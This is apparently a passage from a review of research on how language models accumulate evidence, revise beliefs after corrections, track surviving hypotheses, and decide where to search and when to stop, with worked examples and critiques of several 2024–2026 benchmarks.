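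Zhang and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of the turn-by-turn reasoner described earlier, with the evidence weight b set to 1 and the prior weight a written as γ. A γ below 1 discounts old evidence. For each model and task, they estimated the γ that best matched the predictions. Every estimate was below 1. The estimates were lower for instruction-tuned models than for base models, so the instruction-tuned models seemed to forget faster.

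In this experiment, though, forgetting is the right policy. If every number so far equalled the mean at the time, then ten steps after the jump, a reasoner that weighs all 60 numbers equally would estimate the mean at 1.33, while one with γ = 0.9 would estimate it at −0.61. A perfect Bayesian who thought the mean might change would also discount old observations. The results therefore don't show that these models would forget evidence about something fixed, such as the cause of a crash. The same test without the jump would be more informative about that.

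Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the models update soundly and that most of their error comes from a misspecified model of the world. The distance from a model's predictions to those of the best-fitting discounted reasoner was typically less than 13% of the total, and the distance from that reasoner's predictions to the true probabilities made up the rest.

The second distance includes errors that no reasoner could avoid, because even a perfect learner can't know the new mean right after the jump. This distance also includes the effects of forgetting, because the best-fitting reasoner forgets too. The 13% figure therefore shows that the discounted reasoner imitates these models fairly well, but not that the models update correctly.

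For Llama-3.1-8B on the die task, the match was closer at steps where the model's last layer attended more to earlier rolls, with a correlation of −0.85 between attention and mismatch. This doesn't show that attention caused the better match, because both quantities could have changed over the 100 steps for other reasons.

### Updates that shrink as the game goes on

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for beliefs inside Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as well as in the models' answers. In their simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose action A or B in every round. The prompt describes two types of opponent, for example one that plays A 28% of the time and one that plays it 63% of the time. The model has to work out which type it faces from the full history of play, which the prompt repeats in each round.

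The researchers trained a linear probe to read the model's internal belief. The probe is a simple formula that predicts the opponent's true type from the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt. They also asked the model for the opponent's type and read its answer from token probabilities. They then correlated each change in log odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires, as Imran and colleagues had done for single updates.

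In early rounds, changes in the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than changes in the stated ones, but both followed it less closely later. The correlation for internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10. In a three-player poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor, it fell that far by the third turn. For Llama's internal beliefs about the opponent's type, the slope of the actual change against the correct one started near 1 and later fell below it. The updates still mostly went in the right direction but became too small.

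The slope is better evidence here than in Imran and colleagues' experiment because the prompt in this game states the likelihoods, so the expected change is known exactly. In their experiment, errors in the models' own likelihoods could have flattened the slope. But the slope still depends on the probe as well as the model, and an imperfect probe could make the updates look too small. The decline in the stated beliefs, which are measured without a probe, makes it less likely that the probe is the whole explanation.

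Either growing conservatism about new evidence or forgetting could cause the falling slope. Suppose a reasoner with a = 0.9 and b = 1 has built up 10 bits in favour of one type. At the next turn it loses 1 bit through forgetting. If the new action is worth 1 bit in favour of the same type, the belief doesn't move, even though the reasoner gave the action full weight. If the action is worth 1 bit against that type, the belief falls by 2 bits. Most new actions favour the correct type, which is usually the one the reasoner already believes in, so the slope over all updates falls as the belief grows stronger. Scoring the two kinds of action separately would distinguish forgetting from conservatism, because a reasoner that forgets moves too far on contrary evidence, while a conservative one moves too little.

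A model could also infer the opponent's type from the share of A's and ignore the number of rounds. If the opponent has played A in 3 rounds out of 10, the evidence favours the first type by 3.2 bits. If it has played A in 6 out of 20, the share is the same, but the evidence favours the first type by 6.4 bits. Such a model would give the same answer both times, and each new action would change its answer less as the rounds went on, because it would change the share less.

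The researchers also checked how easily a probe could recover individual actions from Llama at round 15. The first and most recent actions were the easiest to recover, and those from the middle rounds were the hardest. Evidence in the middle of a long record may therefore be the most likely to get lost, though an action that is hard for a probe to recover could still have influenced the model's belief.

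Keeping more than one count was harder. When the types differed only in how often they played A, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, so the model needed a separate count for each colour, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent with several suspects likewise has to track the evidence about each one separately.

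As in the recommender task, the models did not fully use what they had inferred. In a version of the game without described types, choosing the best reply to the model's internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between stated beliefs and actions mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

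### The order of evidence in a trial

The large models in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did best in these experiments. The paper put models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, in the role of a court and gave them evidence from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each model received the evidence in three rounds and decided after each round whether to convict. One order began with the evidence most favourable to conviction, and the other reversed it.

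Cheng and colleagues calculated a Bayesian probability of guilt for trials whose pieces of evidence were roughly independent. When the models had no instructions on how to update, the large models' stated probabilities correlated moderately with the calculated ones, and the small models' correlated more weakly. The researchers conclude that large models approximate Bayesian updating well by default.

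Two features of the test limit that conclusion. A correlation shows that a model gave higher probabilities to stronger cases, but not that it updated them by the right amount. The reference is also approximate, because it depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of how strong each piece of evidence was. Thirty-five people reviewed 435 of these ratings and adjusted 229. Their ratings correlated with the originals at about 0.65 for the prosecution and 0.62 for the defence.

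The order of evidence also mattered. Conviction rates were higher when the prosecution's best evidence came first, even when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule. The largest differences appeared after the first round, when GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases with one order and 22% with the other. These differences are not errors, because the model had seen different evidence in each order at that point. Only a difference after the third round, when the evidence is the same, would violate Bayes' rule.

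Cheng and colleagues call the pattern a primacy bias, meaning that early evidence counts for too much. They also report that conviction rates dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, which doesn't fit that label well. A drop would be correct if the later evidence pointed towards innocence. But if it pointed weakly towards guilt, the probability of guilt should have risen, and a drop would suggest the models were averaging the evidence instead of adding it up. For example, when three items worth 3 bits each are followed by three worth 1 bit each, the total rises from 9 bits to 12, but the average falls from 3 bits to 2.

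Prompts can change these models' default behaviour, so a result obtained under one set of instructions may not hold under another. Instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to use Grether's equation with an evidence weight of 2 raised its first-round conviction rates from 45% to 58% with the defence's order and from 87% to 98% with the prosecution's.

### Three biases in one poker player

A single model can seem to show opposite biases at once. Ilanyan and Jain describe Llama-3.1-70B's errors in their poker experiment as base-rate neglect, inertia and inflated updates. These descriptions are compatible because each refers to a different property of the same beliefs.

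| Description | What it refers to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | The level of the belief | Weak or "trash" hands got a probability of 17%, and the reference gave 66% |
| Inertia | Whether changes follow the evidence | Correlation of about 0.06 with the correct changes |
| Overreaction | The size of the changes | 3 to 6 times too large |

The model's beliefs moved a great deal. The inertia was in the size of the updates, which stayed nearly the same each time and had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence.

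A rough calculation adds a fourth label, "strongly conservative". The slope of one set of changes against another equals their correlation multiplied by the ratio of their typical sizes. The correlation here is 0.06, so if "3 to 6 times" is that ratio, the slope is between 0.18 and 0.36. An experimenter who reported only this slope as the evidence weight b would call the model strongly conservative, even though its typical change was several times too large.

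None of the labels identifies the cause. The 17% could result from giving the prior too little weight, or from having the wrong prior because the model doesn't know how common weak hands are. Random variation in a model's answers would also produce large changes unrelated to the evidence.

### Mixed evidence and runs of failures

None of these five studies involves a long run of negative evidence. The coin task comes closest, since about 75 of the 100 flips of one coin are tails, but heads keep turning up and the prompt includes the running count. The ratings, die rolls and opponents' actions don't all support the same conclusion, the die and the mean change halfway through, and the trials last only three rounds. The studies show that models often make errors when accumulating evidence, especially the smaller and older models, but they don't directly measure what happens after twenty failures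 in a row.

Such a run would be a sharper test of the explanations that these experiments leave open. Take the earlier example of even starting odds and failures with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 each, and let one result favour the hypothesis by 4 to 1 after twenty failures. A reasoner that averages the evidence (taking the mean of the log likelihood ratios as its log odds) would behave very differently from one that forgets:

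| Reasoner | After 1 failure | After 20 failures | After the favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Forgetting (a = 0.9, b = 1) | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Averaging | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

With mixed evidence, a reasoner that averages can look sensible, because the average moves towards the truth as results come in. But in a run of equally informative failures, the average never changes, so the reasoner learns nothing after the first failure. Forgetting is less harmful in such a run, although it again leaves the belief easily swayed.

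## Keeping track of which hypotheses are still possible

Some results either rule a hypothesis out or leave it as it was, so a model doesn't have to weigh them. It only has to keep a correct list of the hypotheses that are still possible. It can err by keeping a hypothesis that the evidence has refuted, dropping one that is still possible, bringing back one that it had rightly eliminated, or failing to restore one after the evidence against it turns out to be wrong.

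### Six faults and a correction

Let B be the list of all candidate hypotheses. After t turns, the surviving set is

S(t) = {h in B : h is consistent with every result up to turn t that still stands}.

In terms of Bayes' rule, every likelihood is 0 or 1. If all candidates start out equally likely and n of them remain, each of those has probability 1/n.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, used a circuit that makes a convenient example. A battery and a switch feed two parallel branches, one with resistors R1 and R2 in series and the other with R3 and R4. Exactly one part is faulty. A broken resistor stops the current in its branch and takes the branch's whole voltage, so the other resistor in that branch has none. These are six of the possible faults:

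| Fault | Current through R4 | Voltage across R4 | Voltage across battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead battery | none | none | none |
| Switch stuck open | none | none | yes |
| R1 broken | yes | yes | yes |
| R2 broken | yes | yes | yes |
| R3 broken | none | none | yes |
| R4 broken | none | yes | yes |

Suppose the readings arrive in this order:

| Turn | Result | Surviving set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No current through R4 | battery, switch, R3, R4 |
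| 2 | No voltage across R4 | battery, switch, R3 |
| 3 | Voltage across the battery | switch, R3 |
| 4 | Correction: the reading at turn 2 was wrong, and R4 does have a voltage | R4 |

A model that still lists R4 at turn 2 has kept a refuted candidate, and a model that leaves out R3 has dropped a candidate that is still possible. If the model lists R1 again at turn 3, it has brought back an eliminated candidate. If it answers "R3" at turn 4, it has failed to restore R4.

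The correct answer at turn 4 had been eliminated by turn 3, so an agent that remembers only its latest list can't find it. New evidence can't raise R4's probability from zero, but a correction can, because it removes an old factor from the product. The agent has to go back to the record and recheck every fault, including those it has eliminated. If the correction had withdrawn the turn 2 reading without replacing it, the set of possible faults would have grown to the switch, R3 and R4.

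Logicians call this problem belief revision. The standard theory, AGM (after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), requires a reasoner to change its beliefs as little as possible when it accepts new information. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) notes that the theory's original rules don't specify how a revision should depend on earlier ones. In the circuit, the record of readings determines this dependence.

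Strict elimination is risky when a wrong result might never be corrected. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) therefore scores a questioning game by giving each answer a likelihood of 0.98 under candidates that match it and 0.02 under candidates that contradict it. One wrong answer lowers the true candidate's odds against a rival that matches it by a factor of 49, but a later correct answer that contradicts the rival restores them.

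### BeliefTrack

Xu and colleagues built the circuit for BeliefTrack, a benchmark that compares the hypotheses a model lists after each turn with those that are still possible. In its other task, rule discovery, the model sees possible rules for three numbers, such as "in ascending order" or "the sum is greater than 10". Each turn shows one or more triples, each labelled YES if it satisfies a hidden rule and NO if it doesn't. The model must list every rule that is still possible, and a program computes the correct list.

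The benchmark reports the rates of three kinds of failure. A Failed Stay is a wrong list after redundant evidence, which leaves the correct list unchanged. A Failed Update is a wrong list right after a correction. A Failed Isolation occurs when a model succeeds on a series of results but fails on the same series when irrelevant comments are added.

In a pilot with 135 rule-discovery examples that included such comments, the error rate was 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0% for GPT-5.2. The main experiment used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers. The table gives their failure rates in percent.

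| Model and method | Rules: Stay | Rules: Update | Rules: Isolation | Circuits: Stay | Circuits: Update | Circuits: Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unaided | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| with instructions | 79.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 48.0 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| trained on rules | 0.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 28.3 | 35.0 |
| trained on circuits | 42.0 | 74.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
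| Qwen3.5-9B, unaided | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| with instructions | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

The scoring raises these failure rates, because Xu and colleagues ran every example three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed. A reported rate of 47% would mean that 19% of single runs failed if every run had the same independent chance of failing, or 47% if the same examples failed every time. The isolation rates for Qwen3.5-9B also come from only 43 examples per task.

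A Failed Stay also doesn't necessarily mean that the model forgot something. A model fails too if its list was already wrong before the redundant evidence arrived, which probably explains much of Qwen2.5-7B's 99%. The rates don't show whether models eliminated too much or too little, because any difference from the correct list counts as a failure. None of the three rates measures ordinary eliminations separately, although a long run of negative results consists mostly of those.

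The published examples suggest that over-elimination is at least part of the problem. In one, the only surviving rule was "mountain or valley", meaning that the middle number is either the largest or the smallest. The triple (9, −3, −6) is neither, so the rule correctly predicts its label, NO. The model correctly determined that the triple doesn't fit the rule, but then eliminated the rule for that reason, even though the negative label agreed with it, and returned an empty list. An empty list can't be right in this task, because the hidden rule always survives. The model detected that something was wrong but didn't recover.

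Another example closely resembles the correction in the circuit above. The model answered "R3 broken" when only "R4 broken" was possible. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a gap between the model's reasoning and its final answer. But the model also misquoted the fault table in its reasoning, listing no voltage for a broken R4, so a reading error alone may explain the answer.

### Prompting, training and distracting comments

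In the second row for each model, the prompt included instructions to keep a list of valid evidence, recheck every candidate at every turn, discard corrected results and restore candidates where appropriate. These instructions helped the older model with some tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B, four of the six failure rates rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance with 100 to 200 examples per test, so the model was evidently not failing because it didn't know the procedure.

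Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a numerical reward for each answer, had a much larger effect. The reward was the number of candidates on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on either list. For example, if the switch and R3 are still possible and the model lists both of them plus R4, the reward is 2/3. Rewarding only perfect lists worked less well. After training on rules, Qwen3.5-9B's average failure rate was 31.1% with that reward and 18.1% with partial credit.

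The tested rules and faults did not appear in training, so the models had not memorised the answers. Training on one task also helped with the other. It also reduced failures caused by irrelevant comments, although the training data contained no such comments. Both tasks require the model to check a short list of candidates against recorded results, so the transfer doesn't show that the training would help an agent debugging software.

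The comments always suggested a wrong hypothesis. Some praised the model for considering it, some confidently asserted that it was correct, and others warned that time was running out. Confident assertions did the most harm, and time pressure usually did the least. Outside a test, though, a confident statement from someone who knows the system is evidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore such remarks might also ignore legitimate feedback.

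The model failed more often as redundant turns accumulated and as the delay between a wrong result and its correction grew. The researchers paused the conversations at each turn and asked the model to rank all the candidates. In failed cases, correct candidates fell in the ranking even though the evidence hadn't changed, and candidates restored by a correction often stayed near the bottom. Sometimes the model ranked a candidate first but still left it off its list.

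Xu and colleagues also took the average difference between the trained and untrained models' internal activity and added it to the untrained model's. On rules, this cut the three failure rates by 49 to 92%. But they had chosen the settings on those same examples, so the better estimate is the 13 to 24% reduction on circuits, where they reused the settings.

### When earlier evidence is withdrawn

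Larger models have trouble with corrections too. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 474 games in which the model queries a program to find something hidden, such as a number or a path through a network. In one version, the program gave a false answer to the model's second query and corrected it on the next turn.

| Model | Games solved | Games solved with a corrected answer |
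|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 36.0% |

Irrelevant text in the rules and replies did less damage, lowering Gemini's success rate to 70.3% and GPT-5.4's to 42.8%. Leaving a previous game in the conversation did no damage. The models could therefore set aside old material when it clearly belonged to a finished game, but were worse at undoing one step in a chain of reasoning. The success rate alone doesn't show whether a model kept the false answer or discarded sound conclusions along with it.

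Models make both errors in tests based on formal logic. *AGM-Bench* (2026) turned the AGM theory's rules into 2,400 artificial reasoning problems and gave them to seven models. The models usually accepted new information and avoided contradictions, but they often changed more beliefs than necessary, including ones unrelated to the new information. Over repeated revisions, they held on to withdrawn information and gave up conclusions that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on single revisions but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Because they started from a higher level, this faster decline doesn't necessarily mean they ended up below the ordinary chat models.

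In *ReviseQA* (2025), Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona added or removed facts and rules at every turn of a conversation and found that models often failed to keep their conclusions consistent. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) made one small edit to a problem's premises and asked whether the earlier conclusion still held. Qwen3-1.7B, tested on only 30 problems, answered 67% of the original questions correctly but 47% of the follow-ups. When the answer should have changed, it kept the old one 60% of the time. Accuracy also fell from 65% to 45% for Qwen3-4B and from 95% to 85% for Phi-4-mini-instruct.

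A model that never changed its answer would look perfect on a test where no belief should change. *Belief Revision* (2024), an earlier benchmark, therefore measured accuracy separately for beliefs that should change and beliefs that should not, then averaged the two.

### Candidates that come back

Patania, Masiero and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as an active Bayesian filter*, looked for candidates that came back after being eliminated. They used games of Twenty Questions in which the players knew the list of candidates, such as eight animals. After each answer, the researchers asked GPT-3 or GPT-4o several times whether each animal fitted the whole dialogue so far. Each animal's score was its share of "yes" replies, rescaled so that all the scores summed to 1.

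In about 80% of the dialogues GPT-3 had generated, an animal with a score of zero later got a positive one, which Patania and colleagues call "resurrection". They also describe a "Bayesian apocalypse", in which every animal scored zero. The same thing happened in the rule-discovery example that ended with an empty list. Showing the model all the animals at once instead of one at a time improved GPT-3's results but made GPT-4o's worse at the most important steps.

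The 80% figure probably overstates how often GPT-3's beliefs changed. Suppose the model has a steady 10% chance of saying "yes" to a wrong animal, and the experimenters ask five times. The animal will score zero with probability 0.59 and above zero with probability 0.41, so it can seem to be ruled out and then become possible again even though the model's chance of saying "yes" is the same. Some reversals may also have corrected mistakes, because Patania and colleagues counted an animal as eliminated when the model had rejected it, and the model sometimes rejected the right one.

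The code-breaking game Mastermind avoids both problems because the rules determine exactly which codes are possible. A code survives only if, were it the secret, every earlier guess would have received the feedback it did. The prompt in *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states this test outright. *Skill-Pro* (2026) includes the log of a game with a four-digit code, using digits from 1 to 6 without repeats. A black peg means a correct digit in the correct place, and a white peg means a correct digit in the wrong place. There are 360 codes at the start, and applying the test to the logged guesses gives these counts:

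| Guess | Feedback | Codes left | Was the guess still possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 0 black, 2 white | 84 | yes |
| 5612 | 1 black, 2 white | 22 | yes |
| 3624 | 1 black, 1 white | 2 | no |
| 1356 | 1 black, 3 white | 1 | no |
| 2356 | 1 black, 2 white | 1 | no |
| 3216 | 3 black, 0 white | 1 | no |

After the third guess, only 3516 and 4651 were possible, and after the fourth only 3516. The fourth guess had identified all four digits, but the model then made two guesses containing a 2, which was not one of them. It also lost the game by resubmitting old guesses several times. A guess already known to be wrong can provide useful information while many codes remain, but not when only one or two are left. One game can't show how often such failures occur. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes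 the same combination as common, with beliefs drifting away from the true state of the problem and actions becoming repetitive.

In a guessing game, errors can also come from the player who answers. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, told models to choose a secret number or object from a list of ten and answer questions about it. When asked after each turn what they had chosen, the models changed their answer at least once in nearly every dialogue. Often this did no harm, because all the replies were true of both items. But in number games, DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself in 81% of dialogues. After a contradiction, even a perfect questioner would have no candidates left. Experimenters can prevent this by having a program answer, or by keeping the secret in the answering model's context.

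### Lists that the model has to write itself

In most real tasks, nobody gives the agent a list of hypotheses. An agent investigating the payment crash has to come up with possible causes as well as rule them out, and it may think of new ones halfway through. It then has to check each new cause against all the earlier test results.

The list therefore doesn't have to shrink. Suppose an agent has ten suspects, a log search clears six, and the agent then thinks of eight more that fit all the evidence. Its list has grown to 12, although the search was informative. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used a procedure of this kind for Twenty Questions. A model proposes candidates, the procedure removes those that contradict earlier answers, and the rest join the survivors from previous turns. Every candidate on the list gets equal probability. A candidate that the model never proposes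 has zero probability, even if it is the right answer.

Without a fixed list, experimenters can't compute the correct surviving set either. For this reason, *GuessingGame* (2025), a test with open-ended questions, tracks broader concepts instead of individual objects. Another solution is to track only the probability of the correct candidate. If all candidates start out equally likely, an answer that eliminates half of them should double that probability, which adds one bit to its base-2 logarithm.

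*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* (2025) tracked the log probability that Qwen3 models assigned to the true answer during games of Twenty Questions. The models struggled to update their beliefs, even when the study controlled for the quality of the questions. The control was needed because a question that eliminates nothing gives a model no reason to update. Further training taught the models to make coherent updates.

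Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were shown games that DeepSeek-V3.2 had played, and the probability they gave the secret word rose steadily on average, especially in games that DeepSeek went on to win. This doesn't show that the models updated correctly, because a probability can rise at every turn and still rise far too little. Without reasoning, and without knowing the list of possible words, the 4-billion-parameter model found the word in only 13% of games after some initial training, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Rewarding the Qwen3 model for questions that raised the probability of the secret word increased its success rate to 34%.

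In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) recorded the hypotheses that models proposed in a game based on the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task, in which people must discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt and 21 did eventually. In the new version, a model sees three things, such as a bat, a bird and a small primate, and must find their category. On each turn, it states a hypothesis and proposes three more things, and a second copy of the model judges whether they fit. The initial examples always come from a narrower category than the true one, so a natural first guess is "vertebrates" when the answer is "animals".

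A model that discovers its guess was too narrow has to come up with a broader category that fits everything it has seen, not just rule out the old guess. GPT-5.2-Chat succeeded in 75% of 100 games, GPT-OSS-120B in 68% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 41%, while the small reasoning models Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano succeeded in 21% and 12%. Both the choice of test and the hypotheses made a large difference. In the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, the share of turns on which its hypothesis only partly overlapped with the true category was 27 percentage points higher than in the games it won.

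Models also proposed rules about spelling, such as that every word starts with the letter "a". At least one such rule appeared in 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's lost games. That figure is high partly because lost games run to the 20-turn limit, which gives the model more chances to propose something odd. A spelling rule can also still be possible if it happens to fit every example so far. Without a fixed list of hypotheses, countless strange rules fit any finite set of results, so the model can't settle on one by elimination alone and has to rely on its prior to ignore most of them.

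## Choosing where to look next and when to stop

An agent's beliefs should determine which log it searches next and when it reports that it can't find the fault. A wrong belief can make it search the wrong place or stop at the wrong time. But an agent can also act badly on a correct belief, and someone who sees only its actions can't tell the two failures apart. An agent that searches one log three times may think the first two searches missed something, or it may have the right answer in its context and fail to use it.

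### What a question is worth

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For N equally likely candidates it is log₂ N, so eight equally likely suspects for the payment crash carry 3 bits. The expected information gain of a question or test is the average amount by which its result will lower the entropy:

expected gain = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result),

where H is the entropy and the sum runs over the possible results. These are two questions about the eight suspects:

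| Question | If yes | If no | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it one of these four? | 4 left, gain of 1 bit | 4 left, gain of 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Is it this one? | 1 left, gain of 3 bits | 7 left, gain of 0.19 bits | 0.54 bits |

A yes-or-no question has an expected gain of at most 1 bit. Asking about a single suspect gains 3 bits one time in eight and 0.19 bits otherwise.

This calculation uses the correct probabilities, but an agent has to use its own estimates. Suppose it has wrongly ruled out four of the eight suspects. Asking whether the cause is among those four would provide 1 bit of information. But the agent gives them a combined probability of zero, so it calculates that the question would provide no information and has no reason to ask it, even though the answer would expose its mistake.

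### When another search is worth its cost

Let S be the chance that the next search succeeds, V the value of success, and c the value of the resources one search uses. One more search gains S × V − c on average and stopping gains nothing, so the agent should keep searching while S × V > c.

In the desk problem, suppose finding the letter saves 80 minutes of rewriting, searching a drawer takes 5 minutes, and you notice the letter 80% of the time when you open the right drawer. The table shows how many minutes a searcher expects the next search to save on average, depending on the weight b they give the evidence.

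| Drawers searched without success | Correct weight (b = 1) | Overreaction (b = 4) | Conservatism (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 8 (next: start again) | 3.6 | under 0.1 | 5.1 |

The correct policy is to search all eight drawers once and then stop. The overreacting searcher gives up after four because it expects searching the next drawer to save 4.6 minutes, less than the 5 minutes it takes. Searching the other four would have saved 38 minutes on average and taken 16. The conservative searcher still considers the desk a likely place after a full search, so it starts again. A second full search saves 28 minutes on average and takes 34.

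The rule is based only on the next step, so it can end a search too soon. If the letter were worth 60 minutes, searching the first drawer would save 4.8 minutes and take 5, but searching the whole desk would save 38 minutes and take 29. Each empty drawer makes the next one more likely to hold the letter, and the rule doesn't account for this.

A belief error also does no harm unless it changes the choice. After four drawers, the conservative searcher's belief is too high, but carrying on is still right. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves more generally that, for agents deciding whether to call another tool, the total loss on a task is the sum of the losses from each wrong decision to stop or continue. An experimenter will therefore count some harmless errors if they score only beliefs, and miss them if they score only actions.

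### Laboratory experiments close to the last ones

Akke and colleagues measured beliefs and choices together. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 to search tables of existing laboratory results for the best combination of components, such as the ligand, base, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction. The seven datasets covered two reactions, two proteins, short peptides, solar-cell materials and metal catalysts, and each had between 301 and 159,129 combinations. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed 3 to 10 combinations and then saw their results.

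Three versions of the prompt separated what a model remembers from what it can work out:

| Prompt | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Default | The real task, with the names and chemical properties of the components |
| Alias | The type of task and the properties, but labels such as "ligand_1" instead of names |
| Blind | An unknown function of unrelated words, such as makes of car and kinds of tree |

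Amino acids kept their names in the alias version, because their properties would have given them away.

Compared with the blind prompt, chemical knowledge was worth about one extra batch of experiments on average, but the benefit was unreliable (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 2.6 batches). Hiding only the names often made little difference, so the models seem to have relied more on chemical properties than on memories of particular compounds. With the default prompt, the models beat the best statistical method on the peptides and the solar-cell materials, but no configuration matched that method on average across the datasets. Prior beliefs sometimes did harm, as when GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand that was actually best.

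After a correction for noisy readings, all five models overreacted to new results at every step and under all three prompts. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. Overconfident starting beliefs can produce the same scores, so they could explain part of the overreaction. They are a less likely explanation for the later steps, or for the blind prompt, which gave the models no chemistry on which to base such confidence.

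The models also chose experiments badly. They proposed combinations closer to those already tried than every statistical method did, except one that deliberately changes a single component of the best result so far. Reasoning made this worse. The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but how strongly they stated that intention did not correlate with how new or how rare their proposed combinations were. Explicitly telling them to explore changed none of the measures.

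Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely try to explore but can't identify the unexplored regions, because they build on whatever results are in the prompt. To test this, the researchers gave the models a tool that ran the statistical method, and then also removed the record of past results from the prompt. The tool alone moved the models about halfway towards the statistical methods that seek out uncertain options. When the record was also removed, the models explored about as much as one of those methods, and their stated intentions predicted their choices better.

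That result supports the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes, since a model without the record has to rely more on a tool that explores well. The extra exploration also didn't measurably improve results. Staying close to known results can even help on datasets where good combinations resemble each other.

### Settling too early

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three games in which pursuing easy early gains can keep a model from finding the best solution. In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven low ones. In TreeSearch, it explores a branching network where some branches start well and then stop improving, while others start badly and end well. In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy as many of 120 hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of those conditions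 are copies of a single condition on four of the variables.

The table shows average scores after 48 queries, as a share of the best possible score. The last row is for a few-line program that explores at random and favours what has worked.

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
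| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

In MaxSatSearch, a random setting satisfies the important condition one time in 16, so 48 random tries would have a 95% chance of satisfying it at least once. Qwen2.5-7B instead changed a few variables at a time. In one typical HillSearch failure, it explored for about six queries and used the other 42 near low peaks. A larger budget helped the program much more than it helped the two models that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined.

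Splitting the 48 queries into four runs of 12 and keeping the best result raised GPT-5's TreeSearch score from 0.63 to 0.94 but made little difference in the other games. A single run could include the same 48 queries, so splitting can't help an optimal player. It helped GPT-5 in TreeSearch because each new run gave the model another chance to settle on a good branch. Replacing the history with periodic summaries helped Qwen2.5-7B in all three games, but the summaries also identified unexplored regions, so the gain didn't come only from shortening the history.

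Early commitment is especially damaging when an agent can get evidence about an option only by trying it. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose 50 times between two other agents, one of which was better at the task. In most runs they settled on one within a few rounds and stayed with it, often the worse one. A few unlucky early results can make the better option look bad, and an agent that then stops choosing it never sees the results that would correct the error. Training doesn't necessarily fix this. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained models on a similar game with more options, and the trained models earned more than the untrained one but were also more likely to abandon the best option for good.

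### Asking well and using the answers

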